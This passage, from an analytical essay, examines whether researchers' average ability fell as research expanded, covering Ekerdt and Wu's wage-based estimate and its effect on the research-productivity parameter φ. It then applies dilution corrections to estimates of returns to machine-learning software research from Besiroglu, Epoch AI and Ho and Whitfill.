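The estimate may be too high. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that an author who writes many papers in a short time has more chances to trigger the detector, so the apparent date of adoption may depend on output. They also excluded the core AI subjects from this part of the study, to separate the effect of language models from the boom in AI research, so the figure for machine learning could be quite different. The models in use by mid-2024 were also much weaker than today's.

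Language models have also made good prose a less reliable sign of a paper's quality. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without them, but a lower chance among papers written with them. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024, so the result applies to machine learning. Some of the weak papers may come from established researchers, who can now write up minor results they would once have left unpublished.

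The conference figures suggest that the effect has grown. Between 2021 and 2025, submissions to NeurIPS and ICML rose by 24% and 22% a year, not much faster than the 19% growth in computer-science authors on arXiv. ICML's submissions then doubled in one year. The number of researchers almost certainly did not double, so people must have submitted more papers each or moved papers from other conferences. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, ICML's program chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, complain of authors who submit many small variations on one theme, and say that generative AI has made the problem worse. ICLR rejected papers in 2026 for citing publications that did not exist.

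New conference rules will make future figures harder to compare with past ones. NeurIPS (2026) required papers in its position-paper track to be substantially human-written. For 2027, ICLR limits each author to 20 submissions, or to one if the author has never published at a major conference. A drop in papers from newcomers would then reflect the limit, regardless of any change in their ability.

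### What the papers can establish

These studies cast doubt on a very large fall in quality at the top of the field before 2022. NeurIPS accepted about ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, if its average growth of 26% a year was steady. Under strict sorting from a fixed pool with α = 2, average quality would have fallen by about two thirds. But Ma and colleagues found that citations per NeurIPS paper were fairly stable from year to year, with modest peaks around 2019 and 2023. Changes in citing habits could hide a fall of 10% or 20%, but only very large changes could hide a fall of two thirds.

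This evidence covers only papers that a selective conference accepted. Most people who post papers on arXiv never publish at NeurIPS, so the average researcher in the field could have become considerably worse over the same period. For those people, and for all researchers since the use of language models to write papers began, publication records cannot distinguish a change in the researchers from a change in how they publish.

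## Correcting economy-wide growth estimates for researcher quality

Papers are a poor measure of researchers' ability. Pay may be a better one, because employers who misjudge researchers overpay the weak ones and lose the good ones. Ekerdt and Wu use American pay data to estimate that researchers' average ability has halved since 1960 as research expanded. The best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find does not adjust for such a decline.

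### What the wage deflator removes

That evidence comes from Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), who divide growth by the "effective number of researchers" to get research productivity. For the whole American economy, the effective number is investment in intellectual property products, such as research and software, divided by the average wage of men with at least a bachelor's degree. If investment is $10 billion and the wage is $100,000, there are 100,000 effective researchers.

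The division is there because research spending rises with wages even when nobody does any more research. The method also gives more weight to expensive people, since a researcher who earns twice the average graduate wage counts as two. By this measure, research input has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has been flat or falling. (Bloom and colleagues do not always use spending. For health they count scientific articles or clinical trials, as Clancy's OECD review explains, which brings in all the problems of counting papers.)

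As Ekerdt and Wu object, dividing research spending by researchers' own average pay would only give back the headcount, because average pay already contains average quality. Bloom and colleagues use the pay of all male graduates instead, which makes the result slightly more complicated. Leaving aside spending on equipment,

measured input = L × (q_R/q_G) × (p_R/p_G)

Here q is average quality, p is the price of a unit of quality, R stands for researchers and G for male graduates in general.

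The measure picks up dilution only when researchers' ability falls relative to that of other graduates, lowering q_R/q_G, so it misses a decline that both groups share equally. Ekerdt and Wu find that nearly all of the decline was in general ability, which researchers share with other graduates. This would explain why Ekerdt and Wu's headcount of researchers and Bloom and colleagues' effective number have grown by similar amounts since 1960.

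A pay boom distorts the measure through the other ratio, p_R/p_G. Suppose AI companies double what they pay their researchers while ordinary graduate pay rises by 10%. Measured input rises by 82%, even if the same people are doing the same work. If the higher pay attracts better researchers, some of that increase is real, but we cannot tell how much from spending data. Like unmeasured dilution, this error makes research look less productive than it is.

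### Finding ability in pay data

Ekerdt and Wu start with the National Survey of College Graduates, which asks people what they mainly do at work. They count people as researchers if they work in science, engineering or a related field and mainly do research or development. Job titles alone would not be enough to identify researchers, because in a third of science and engineering occupations, fewer than 40% of workers are researchers.

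The survey data begin in 1993, so Ekerdt and Wu combined them with census data on occupations to go back to 1960. This works if the share of researchers within each occupation changed slowly. It did during the years the survey covers, but nobody can check whether it did in the 1960s.

Researchers rose from 0.6% of the labour force in 1960 to 1.4% in 2017. Over the same period, graduates rose from 10.5% of workers to 37%, while the share of graduates who did research fell from 5.6% to 3.7%. Researchers' share of the workforce therefore grew because many more people went to college. The same thing happened across 18 rich countries between 1980 and 2010, when researchers' share of the population doubled and their share of graduates fell by about a fifth.

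Ekerdt and Wu use the spread of pay to infer how this affected ability. When the top 37% of people go to college instead of the top 10%, graduates include many less able people alongside the same very able ones, so their pay should vary more. If ability is normally distributed, its variance among graduates rises from 17% to 30% of the variance in the whole population. In the data, the variance of researchers' log pay roughly doubled between 1960 and 2017, rising by 0.21, and that of other graduates rose by 0.24.

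Pay dispersion is weak evidence of how graduates sort themselves between research and other work, so Ekerdt and Wu also followed people who answered the survey more than once between 2010 and 2015. They assumed that people who switch are close to the margin between the two. Researchers who left research had earned about 8% less than those who stayed, and people who moved into research had earned about 20% more than the colleagues they left. The marginal researcher therefore seems to be somewhat below the research average, while the same kind of person is well above the average in other graduate jobs.

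Ekerdt and Wu found the same pattern in a separate government survey, the Current Population Survey. People leaving science and engineering jobs earned 15% less than those who stayed, and people about to enter them earned 22% more than their colleagues. However, not everyone who switches is necessarily marginal. About 24% of researchers left research between one survey and the next, and some of them probably became managers because they were good at their jobs.

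Finally, Ekerdt and Wu found the ability distribution that made their Roy model best fit the pay data. In that distribution, general ability varies far more than specialized ability. The standard deviation of log ability is 1.34 for general ability, 0.26 for research and 0.21 for other graduate work. The last two abilities have a correlation of 0.96, so people who are good at research are nearly always good at other graduate work too.

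### How far ability fell

In their November 2024 draft, Ekerdt and Wu estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 48.9% between 1960 and 2017. The paper is now forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*, and in the journal version's appendix, dated July 2026, they estimate a fall of 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. When they repeated the estimate on 1,000 random resamples of the data, it mostly moved by a few percentage points. This rules out sampling error as an explanation for the fall, but it does not test the model's assumptions.

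The draft's figure seems too low for its own model. With a standard deviation of σ = 1.335, the log-normal formula for average quality implies that graduates' average ability falls by 55% as the share of people who go to college rises from 10.5% to 37%. Research-specific ability rises by about 3% because a smaller share of graduates become researchers, so the total fall is about 54%.

This formula gives the draft's 48.9% only if 1.335 is a variance, as the draft's table labels it. Pay variance in the model would then rise by about 0.17, but Ekerdt and Wu report a rise of 0.22, which requires 1.335 to be a standard deviation. The 2026 estimate is closer to 54% than to 48.9%, but it covers more years and uses a different measure of pay, so it can't establish which reading is correct.

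### From ability to φ

Economists usually measure technology in the whole economy by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. If it grows at a steady rate and λ is 1,

φ = 1 − (Δln L + Δln average quality) ÷ Δln A

Ekerdt and Wu use annual growth rates of 2.6% for headcount and 1.5% for productivity. Their results imply that the headcount rate is about 2.58% before rounding.

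| | Quality constant | Quality falls by 48.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of headcount, per year | 2.58% | 2.58% |
| Change in average quality, per year | 0 | −1.18% |
| Growth of effective research input, per year | 2.58% | 1.40% |
| φ | −0.72 | 0.07 |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.58 | 1.07 |
| Long-run growth if population grows 1% a year | 0.58% | 1.08% |

The correction makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high. After 138 years, an economy growing at the higher rate would be twice as rich as one growing at the lower rate.

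Ekerdt and Wu also describe the decline in ability as 0.86% a year, but that is 48.9% divided by 57 years. Because the formula uses logarithms, the right figure is −ln(0.511)/57, or 1.18% a year. Putting 0.86% into the formula would give a φ of −0.15. The 2026 estimate implies that ability declined by 1.22% a year, which would raise φ to about 0.10 if headcount and productivity grew at the same rates as in the draft.

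The headcount figure is less reliable. Growth of 2.6% a year multiplies the number of researchers by about 4.4 in 57 years, but the same draft reports a more than sixfold increase, which requires growth of at least 3.1% a year. At 3.1%, φ rises from −1.10 to −0.31, and predicted long-run growth becomes 1.6 times as high instead of 1.85 times.

In both versions φ rises by 0.79, which is 1.18 divided by 1.5. The increase depends only on how fast quality fell and how fast productivity grew. If productivity grew at 1%, the increase would be 1.18, and at 2% it would be 0.59.

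φ also depends on whether productivity growth was steady. If the growth rate had halved over the 57 years, φ would be about 0.8 lower with or without the correction. A slowdown of that size would therefore hide the whole effect of dilution from anyone looking only at the final estimate.

A correction of 0.79 is large, but too small to reconcile other researchers' values of φ. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole economy imply −2.1, while Peters estimated 0.88 from the arrival of expelled populations in Germany after the Second World War. In the abstract of their revised paper, Ekerdt and Wu no longer write that long-run growth nearly doubles, only that accounting for selection can raise it substantially. They estimate that research productivity, adjusted for ability, declined half as much as earlier work found.

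### Temporary and permanent diminishing returns

Dilution depends on research's share of the workforce and duplication on the number of researchers, so they have different consequences for long-run growth.

If a country's population doubles and the share of people working in research stays the same, average researcher quality does not change and effective research input doubles. But if λ is 0.5, each doubling of input yields only 41% more discoveries.

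On a path of steady growth, with a constant research share, technology grows at

λ × population growth ÷ (1 − φ)

Average quality has stopped changing, so it does not appear in this formula. Ekerdt and Wu treat λ and φ as permanent sources of diminishing returns because the formula includes both.

Correcting for researcher quality reduces the predicted slowdown in productivity growth when research stops expanding faster than the population. In the uncorrected calculation, research input has been growing at 2.58% a year. If the research share stops rising and the population grows at 1%, input growth falls to 1% and productivity growth falls from 1.5% to 0.58%. In the corrected calculation, effective input has been growing at only 1.40%. Headcount growth slows by just as much, but quality also stops declining, so productivity growth falls only to 1.08%.

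Growth rates determine r, but they cannot separate λ from φ on their own. The quality correction multiplies r by 1.85 whatever λ is. If λ were 0.75, for example, the correction would raise φ from −0.29 to 0.30.

"Temporary" can also mean a very long time. Researchers were still only 1.4% of the American workforce in 2017, so their share could double six more times. In the estimated model, the number of people who go to college matters most. If graduates rose from 37% to 50% of the workforce, their average ability would fall by another 20%.

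### Test scores and patents

In the 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu look for the decline in data that do not involve pay. They compare scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which measures verbal and mathematical skills, from two surveys that began following young Americans in 1979 and 1997. People in the later survey who went into science and engineering had lower and more varied scores than their counterparts in the earlier one. Other workers' scores showed no such change.

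The result holds whether scientists and engineers are defined as everyone who ever had such a job in the first 25 years of the survey or only as those who spent more than half of their working hours in one. Like the Danish test scores, the decline is consistent with a growing field recruiting less able people. But most scientists and engineers are not full-time researchers, and we can't tell from a lower score how much less research someone will do, so the scores are much better evidence for the direction of the pay estimate than for its size.

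The patent data cover everyone named as an inventor on a US patent granted from 1980 to 2019, including people who live abroad. Ekerdt and Wu added up the citations that each inventor's patents from a given year received over the next ten years. They compared inventors who got their first patents in different decades.

| Decade of first patent | Log citations relative to the 1980s | Percentage difference | With controls for technology and co-authors (log) | Average experience, years |
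|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 1990s | −0.14 | −13% | −0.13 | 2.3 |
| 2000s | −0.36 | −30% | −0.34 | 2.4 |
| 2010s | −0.57 | −43% | −0.54 | 1.9 |

Breakthrough patents also became rarer in later cohorts, although with the same controls the 1990s cohort was hardly different from the 1980s one.

Ekerdt and Wu warn that the gaps could still reflect inexperience rather than declining ability, even though they count only each inventor's first ten years. But they note that average experience differs little between cohorts.

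Because of the ten-year limit, an inventor who started in 1985 drops out of the data before anyone who started in 2010 appears, so the regression never compares the two in the same year. Instead, it compares each decade's cohort with the previous decade's, from the 1980s to the 2010s, and adds up the differences. In each comparison, the earlier cohort has been inventing for longer. If the cohorts were equally able but the more experienced group in any year received about 0.19 more in log citations, the regression would show gaps of about −0.19, −0.38 and −0.57, close to those in the table. This can happen even when average experience is similar across cohorts, because the regression compares people in the same year. The patent results are therefore weak evidence of declining ability, unless experience has little effect on citations.

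### Does wider pay dispersion mean weaker researchers?

Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge a larger weakness in the pay estimate. They attribute the entire increase in graduates' pay dispersion to selection, but dispersion can also rise because employers start to reward ability more. If a company's best engineer used to earn 50% more than its average one and now earns 100% more, pay dispersion has risen even though the engineers are the same people.

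They considered roughly allowing for such changes by subtracting the smaller rise in pay dispersion among workers without degrees. They decided against it because they thought that rise mostly had causes specific to those workers, and subtracting it could make the estimated decline in ability much too small. They also point out that other influences could have narrowed the spread of graduates' pay, in which case selection would have widened it by more than the data show.

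In the 2026 appendix, nearly all of the increase in dispersion is within occupations, so it does not come from a changing mix of jobs. Researchers under 35 show a similar increase, so ageing is not the cause either. Neither check rules out a rise in the reward for ability, which would also increase dispersion within occupations and among younger researchers.

The best support for Ekerdt and Wu's model comes from other studies. Carneiro and Lee estimated that graduates' pay advantage would have been about 30% higher if their average ability had not declined between 1960 and 2000. The model's figure is 32%. The model also implies that graduates are a little under two standard deviations above non-graduates in general ability, which is within the range of 1.44 to 3.75 that Hendricks and Schoellman found.

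The estimate is also fairly robust to how much of the increase in dispersion selection explains. With everything else in the model unchanged, the log-normal formula gives a fall in ability of 54% if selection explains all of the increase, 44% if it explains half, and about 34% if it explains a quarter. The fall shrinks slowly because the dispersion that the model explains depends on the square of σ. Over 57 years, a 34% fall would raise φ by about 0.48 instead of 0.79.

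The pool of potential researchers may also have changed. In 1960, 94% of American doctors and lawyers were white men, and by 2010 that had fallen to 62%, according to *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst, Jones and Klenow, 2019). The paper estimates that better use of women's and black men's talents explains between 20% and 40% of the growth in market output per person over those fifty years. If research gained able people in the same way, that would have offset some of the dilution.

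Ekerdt and Wu tested how much it matters if average ability differs between groups. Attributing all differences between groups defined by sex and race to ability gives a fall of 53.1%, almost the same as before. Immigration matters more. For 1970 to 2021, the fall shrinks from 37.6% to 31.7% if immigrant researchers' higher pay entirely reflects greater ability. Ekerdt and Wu regard this as an extreme case, because it would put the average immigrant at the 95th percentile of research ability among people born in the United States. But in a field that recruits as internationally as machine learning, even a much smaller advantage could offset some of the dilution.

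### A small field that recruits among graduates

The estimated halving of researchers' ability does not apply to machine learning, because nearly all of the decline comes from the spread of college education. Sorting between research and other graduate jobs slightly raised researchers' ability, because research took a shrinking share of graduates. Machine learning instead took a growing share of people who mostly had degrees already or would have got them anyway.

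The relevant part of the model is therefore the choice between graduate jobs, where selection is weak. If we treat machine learning as the research sector and it grows from 0.1% to 1% of graduates, Ekerdt and Wu's estimates imply that researchers' average ability falls by only 12%, so ten times as many researchers supply 8.8 times the effective input. Rising college attendance adds a slower decline. At the average pace since 1960, it would lower graduates' general ability by about 10% over ten years.

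There are two reasons to think that 12% is too low. The first is that pay probably varies less than research output, because companies can rarely capture everything a discovery is worth and many employers avoid very large pay gaps between colleagues. A standard deviation of 0.26 means that someone one standard deviation above the average is only 29% more productive, which is hard to reconcile with how unevenly scientists produce papers and patents. If output varied four times as much as pay in logs, the same tenfold expansion would lower average ability by 39%.

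The other reason is that the model leaves out selection on general ability after college. It assumes that general ability is equally valuable in research and other graduate jobs, and is unrelated to whether a person's specialized talents suit research better than other work, so a brilliant graduate is no more likely to become a researcher than a mediocre one. But admissions committees and employers prefer the brilliant one. A small field with many applicants may therefore have started with people far above the graduate average, and would lose some of that advantage as it grew.

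Other evidence suggests less dilution. People who moved into research during the survey earned only about 6% less than the researchers who stayed, so even a large inflow of similar people would not lower the average much. Shu found that workers who moved from manufacturing into professional services earned more than the people already there. Pay has risen much faster in machine learning than in the research sector as a whole, which could attract graduates with very good alternatives.

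The pay data are therefore consistent with anything from a small to a fairly large decline in researcher quality when a field expands among graduates. They don't support a halving with each tenfold increase, and they come from a period when most researchers worked outside AI.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

All of these calculations use economy-wide productivity to assess research. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, a Census Bureau working paper, proposes instead that growth has become harder to achieve even though ideas have not become harder to find. Research first has to produce ideas, and companies then have to turn them into more output, but productivity data show only the end result.

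For example, suppose the number of researchers rises sixfold and their average ability halves, so effective research input triples. Suppose also that each unit of ability produces as many ideas as before, but each idea adds a third as much to growth, perhaps because companies adopt it more slowly. Growth then stays constant. Someone who compared productivity growth with the number of researchers would conclude that ideas are six times as hard to find. Correcting for ability reduces the factor to three, and the remaining factor reflects only the fall in how much each idea adds to growth.

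Measuring a particular technology, such as chip density or crop yields, avoids much of this problem, and Bloom and colleagues find falling research productivity there as well. Clancy also mentions an objection from critics such as Guzey and Rischel, who think this approach overlooks the new technologies that research creates. Returns can decline within every existing technology while researchers keep creating new ones where progress is easy.

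There is also some disagreement about what "harder" means. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* (2017), in a short comment on the study, questions why steady percentage growth should be the standard. The quality correction makes the choice of standard matter more. With φ at −0.72, each doubling of technology cuts the absolute improvement from a unit of research by 39%, so ideas are getting harder to find in both absolute and percentage terms. With φ at 0.07, the absolute improvement rises by 5%. A research workforce of constant size and ability would then improve technology by slightly more each year in absolute terms, while the percentage growth rate kept falling.

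## Estimates of research productivity in machine learning

Machine learning avoids some of the problems with economy-wide productivity data because researchers don't have to infer progress from companies' output. They measure it with standard tests, or by how much less computing a task needs than it used to. Several economists and AI forecasters have compared this progress with the number of people working on it, but almost none adjusted for the quality of those people. This omission affects their estimates, but often less than their choices about whom to count as a researcher and how much of the progress to attribute to computing power.

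### Besiroglu's dissertation

Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 master's dissertation was an early comparison of machine-learning results with the research input behind them. Besiroglu took the results from 93 benchmarks, which are standard tests such as labelling a fixed set of photographs, and measured research input using publication records. Besiroglu found that research productivity fell by 4% to 26% a year.

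According to *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a What's New Under the Sun essay that reviews the dissertation, Besiroglu measured research input as the number of different people who had published on each topic in Web of Science, an index of academic journals, or on arXiv. In computer vision, which deals with images, this number rose about tenfold while progress did not visibly speed up. Improvement per researcher must therefore have fallen by about nine tenths, which takes less than eight years at a decline of 26% a year. Natural language processing and machine learning on graphs (networks of linked items) followed the same pattern.

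Benchmarks can produce some of this decline because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. A program that improves from 60% to 80% gains 20 points and one that improves from 90% to 95% gains only five, though both halve their errors. In a later paper, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu and two colleagues add the log of the proportional gain in accuracy to the log of the proportional cut in errors. The first improvement then counts as 0.98 and the second as 0.75. Raw accuracy would show a much steeper fall in productivity as a benchmark neared its ceiling, whoever did the research.

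### Duplication, dilution or both

Besiroglu also found that output per researcher dropped as the field grew. This crowding effect looks like duplication, but headcounts and results alone can't rule out dilution, as the selection models showed. If average quality falls in proportion to L^(−δ), the number of discoveries at a given level of technology grows with headcount raised to the power

λ × (1 − δ)

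An exponent of 0.5 could result from duplication alone (λ = 0.5, δ = 0), dilution alone (λ = 1, δ = 0.5) or a mixture of the two, such as λ = 0.75 and δ = 1/3.

Data on the output of researchers who were already in the field would help separate duplication from dilution. With an exponent of 0.5 on the number of researchers, a field that grows fourfold doubles its output, so output per researcher halves. If duplication explains the whole decline, the existing researchers' output also halves. If dilution explains it, they produce as much as before and newcomers average a third of that. Yearly author counts can't distinguish the two cases.

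There are good reasons to expect duplicated research. *Position* (2024), which argues for publishing negative results, says machine learning is inefficient because so many people work in it and rarely report failed experiments, which others then use computing power to repeat. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) adds that when papers appear faster than anyone can synthesise them, they become harder to find, place in context and replicate. Neither paper estimates how much output the field loses.

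The burden of knowledge could contribute too. The average NeurIPS paper cited about 11 works in 1987 and about 61 in 2022, and the number fell slightly over the next two years. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find* treats the growth in reference lists and teams since 1983 as decent evidence that the burden is rising in AI, although longer lists may also reflect better search tools. A rising burden would complicate the comparison with incumbents. Incumbents have already done much of the reading, so the burden would hold back newcomers more, and the resulting gap would look like dilution.

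Researchers also cannot separate crowding (a low λ) from ideas getting harder to find (a low φ) when growth rates are steady. Erdil and colleagues show a severe case of this problem in Bloom and colleagues' data on the American economy, where research input and productivity have a correlation of 0.974. As a result, the 67 years of data provide about as much information for separating the two exponents as three independent years would. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that research input has no effect on productivity.

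### Epoch AI's estimates of returns to software research

Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, were mainly interested in r for software. They measured output by how fast the computing or data needed for a task had fallen. They mostly measured input by the number of different authors in OpenAlex, a database of publications. For computer vision, they counted people who had written papers that OpenAlex labels as both computer vision and deep learning.

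For most kinds of software, they had only one number for output, an average growth rate over several years, so they used Bayesian inference, which starts from a broad range of possible values and gives more weight to those that make the observed growth likely. Before they looked at the output data, their assumptions put r between 0.03 and 37.5 with 90% probability. The single observation from computer vision narrowed that to between 0.82 and 2.42, with a median of 1.44.

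| Software | Efficiency doubles every | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

(Reinforcement learning trains programs by trial and error. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming finds the best way to allocate resources under constraints.)

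The ranges leave out some of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, notes that one observation is not enough to test whether the model fits, and that the computer-vision figure measures the efficiency of training a system, while the argument about whether r exceeds 1 is about the efficiency of running one. The estimates don't confirm Besiroglu's crowding effect. The median λ for computer vision is 1.41, which would mean that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way, but the 90% range runs from 0.29 to 6.02.

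None of these series adjusts for quality. Erdil and colleagues mention Ekerdt and Wu's point that the marginal researcher may be less productive than the average one, but they raise it as a problem with spending data and do not adjust their author counts for it.

It is hard to believe that effective input in computer vision grew at only two thirds of the rate of headcount over the whole period, which would raise the median r from 1.44 to roughly 2.2. Erdil and colleagues report that dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of the number of authors gives 1.45. Efficiency that doubles every nine months grows at a log rate of 0.92 a year, so the number of authors must have grown at a log rate of about 0.64, or 89% a year, which is nearly 600-fold from 2012 to 2022. For effective input to have grown at two thirds of that rate, the average author in 2022 would have had to be about an eighth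 as good as the average author in 2012.

Most of that growth can't have come from new researchers. Deep learning was a small specialty in 2012, and many people already working on computer vision took it up afterwards. This series counts them as entrants even if they had long careers. A broader count would avoid this problem but give a very different answer. r would be about 5.9 at 17% a year, the earlier rough estimate of growth for machine learning as a whole. The right input is probably in between, since computer vision borrows ideas from the rest of the field without using all of its work.

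Epoch AI puts more weight on computer chess, where it has frequent data on progress. Its estimate of r for the chess program Stockfish is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. It measures research input by the number of tests the project runs on proposed changes, so a miscount of people cannot bias the estimate. Dilution could still affect the estimate if new contributors propose worse changes, because each successful change would then need more tests.

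Stockfish is also an example of how dividing growth rates can mislead. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year and its tests by 23%, which gives a ratio of 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full data. Dividing growth rates works well when both series grow steadily, but these did not.

### A measure of quality for machine-learning papers

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* adjusts for quality. Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict each paper's citation count and the prestige of the journal or conference that published it. The network used information about the authors, such as their past publications and their institutions' funding. It compressed this information into a single number before making its predictions, and that number served as the measure of the team's quality.

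On papers outside the network's training data, the measure predicted more than 55% of the variation in each outcome, four to five times as much as common measures such as the authors' previous citations. It also worked for people with at most two earlier papers, who are numerous in a boom and whose publication records otherwise predict almost nothing.

Besiroglu and colleagues then applied it to 136 results in computer vision. In their simplest combined estimate, a team with a 1% higher quality score made progress about 0.28% faster, and a team with 1% more computing made progress about 0.15% faster. If better teams get more done with the same computing, a headcount of researchers omits differences in quality that affect progress.

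But these figures can't be used to correct a growth rate, because they come from comparing teams in the same year and don't show whether the average team improved or declined between 2012 and 2021. Comparing average scores across years wouldn't show this either, because the score has no natural unit, as Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge. If a team's true quality were the square of its score, a 1% difference in quality would correspond to only 0.14% faster progress. The network also takes the publication date as a separate input, so it can account for a general change in citations through the date instead of the authors.

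### Newer estimates that include computing

Two estimates from 2025 treat computing as a separate input. They differ widely on how much it contributes, and therefore on how much researcher quality can matter.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, model AI output over several decades as

output = constant × computing^0.2 × headcount^0.8

The exponents come from the accounts of American research organizations, which suggest that about 80% of the value these organizations produce goes to staff. Headcount includes everyone in occupations relevant to AI research. With an exponent of 0.8 on labor, halving average staff quality would cut output by 43%, so dilution should be visible in this model.

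Papers and patents mostly exceeded the model's predictions in earlier years and have usually fallen short in the last decade, as they would if newer researchers were weaker. But measures of what AI systems can do show the opposite pattern. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that they underestimated the recent growth of AI computing, because they assumed that AI's share of all computing was constant. The computing used for milestone AI models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2022. At that rate, and with an exponent of 0.2, computing alone would double output every two and a half years. Their benchmark index doubles every two and a half to three years, so computing would account for all of its growth, with no contribution from a growing workforce, whatever its quality.

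One of the two estimates in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses the number of papers as the input, partly because more productive researchers publish more. This adjusts only crudely for researcher quality, and the adjustment fails if language models let the same person write more papers. The resulting values of r are above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but their ranges are wide.

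The other estimate uses data on OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025. Ho and Whitfill give yearly log growth rates of 0.85 for staff, 1.3 for computing and 1.1 for software efficiency, which is how efficiently developers turn computing into a trained language model. The first two rates correspond to the 2.3-fold and 3.7-fold yearly growth mentioned earlier, and the third means that software efficiency tripled each year.

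The staff rate fits the doubling or tripling that Cunningham and colleagues cite for leading AI companies, but that range is wide. If headcount were the only input, doubling would imply an r of 1.6 and tripling an r of 1.0. The computing rate comes from OpenAI's yearly spending, so it is too low if each dollar bought more computing over time.

The software rate is an average from outside studies, and Ho and Whitfill assume it held steady. They note that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have raised the rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures around the time these models appeared in 2024, though mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and companies have concentrated their efforts. If software progress was accelerating, dividing growth rates underestimates r.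 For example, with φ = 0 and progress speeding up by 10% a year, the estimate would be about 0.08 too low.

### Correcting r for dilution

Suppose that OpenAI's effective labour, meaning headcount times average quality, grew at two thirds of the rate of its headcount, or 0.57 a year instead of 0.85. If labour is the only input, the correction is a single division:

- without dilution: r = 1.1 ÷ 0.85 = 1.29
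- with dilution: r = 1.1 ÷ 0.57 = 1.94

Slower growth in research input produced the same growth in software, so r is 1.5 times as high.

Computing changes these estimates a great deal. Ho and Whitfill estimate its weight from OpenAI's spending. In 2024 the company spent about $1 billion on computing for research and $700 million on salaries, so computing made up 59% of the total. A more careful calculation gives about 75%, and they settle on two thirds. Dilution need not distort this weight, because a company that hired twice as many people, each half as good and half as well paid, would have the same wage bill.

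With a weight of two thirds on computing and one third on labour, research input grew at

(2/3 × 1.3) + (1/3 × 0.85) = 0.87 + 0.28 = 1.15

and r is 1.1 ÷ 1.15, or 0.96. This is the return when computing and labour grow together. If only labour grows, research input rises a third as fast, so the return to labour alone is 0.32.

Dilution lowers labour's contribution from 0.28 to 0.19 and total input growth from 1.15 to 1.06. The combined r rises to 1.04, and the return to labour alone rises to 0.35. The correction is 9% instead of 50% because most input growth came from computing, whose quality the calculation holds constant.

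The weight on computing therefore matters more than dilution. Here are the same OpenAI growth rates with other weights, including Douglas and Verstyuk's 0.2. Besiroglu and colleagues' main combined estimate for computer vision implies a weight of roughly a third.

| Weight on computing | Combined r, no dilution | Combined r, with dilution | Labour alone, no dilution | Labour alone, with dilution |
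|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.94 | 1.29 | 1.94 |
| 0.2 | 1.17 | 1.54 | 0.94 | 1.23 |
| 1/3 | 1.10 | 1.36 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 2/3 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 3/4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The labour columns give the return to effective labour, not to headcount. If the next recruits dilute quality as the earlier ones did, doubling headcount raises effective labour by only 59%. At a weight of two thirds, the return to headcount is two thirds of 0.35, or 0.23, compared with 0.32 without dilution. Correcting for dilution therefore raises the estimated return to effective labour but lowers the estimated return to headcount.

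Two thirds, the ratio that strict sorting from a fixed pool would produce at α = 3, is also a severe assumption. It implies that over three years OpenAI's staff grew about 13-fold while the average employee became 57% less productive. The pay-based estimate for a field that recruits among graduates was much milder, a 12% fall in ability for tenfold growth. Effective labour would then grow at 94% of the rate of headcount. With labour as the only input, r would rise from 1.29 to 1.37. With a two-thirds weight on computing, the return to labour alone would barely change. If high pay instead raised the average quality of OpenAI's staff by 5% a year, the labour-only r would fall to about 1.22.

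All of this assumes that a company can replace people with computing fairly easily. Besiroglu and colleagues found that this fit their vision data. But Ho and Whitfill cite a 2025 study by Whitfill and Wu in which computing and labour are strong complements, once the estimate allows for the need for experiments at the scale of the largest models. In that case, the weights shift over time towards whichever input is scarcer. Computing grew faster than staff at OpenAI, so labour's weight would have risen, and weaker recruits would have held back research more.

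### Ways to adjust for quality in a boom

A better correction would measure quality directly instead of assuming how fast it fell. The obvious candidates are pay, citations, experience and the record of a fixed group of researchers, but rapid growth makes each of them less reliable.

Douglas and Verstyuk justify using a headcount that ignores quality by pointing out that wages in the occupations they study have kept a constant premium over the average wage since 1970. But a wage is quality multiplied by the price of quality, and that price rises in a boom. If average quality fell by 20% while demand raised the price by 25%, the premium would not change.

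Ekerdt and Wu's estimate compares people within the same year, which removes the effect of a general rise in pay. Its main weakness is that pay gaps can also widen because employers reward ability more. If companies compete harder for the best-known researchers, the measured quality of those people rises, which can hide real dilution among lesser-known researchers.

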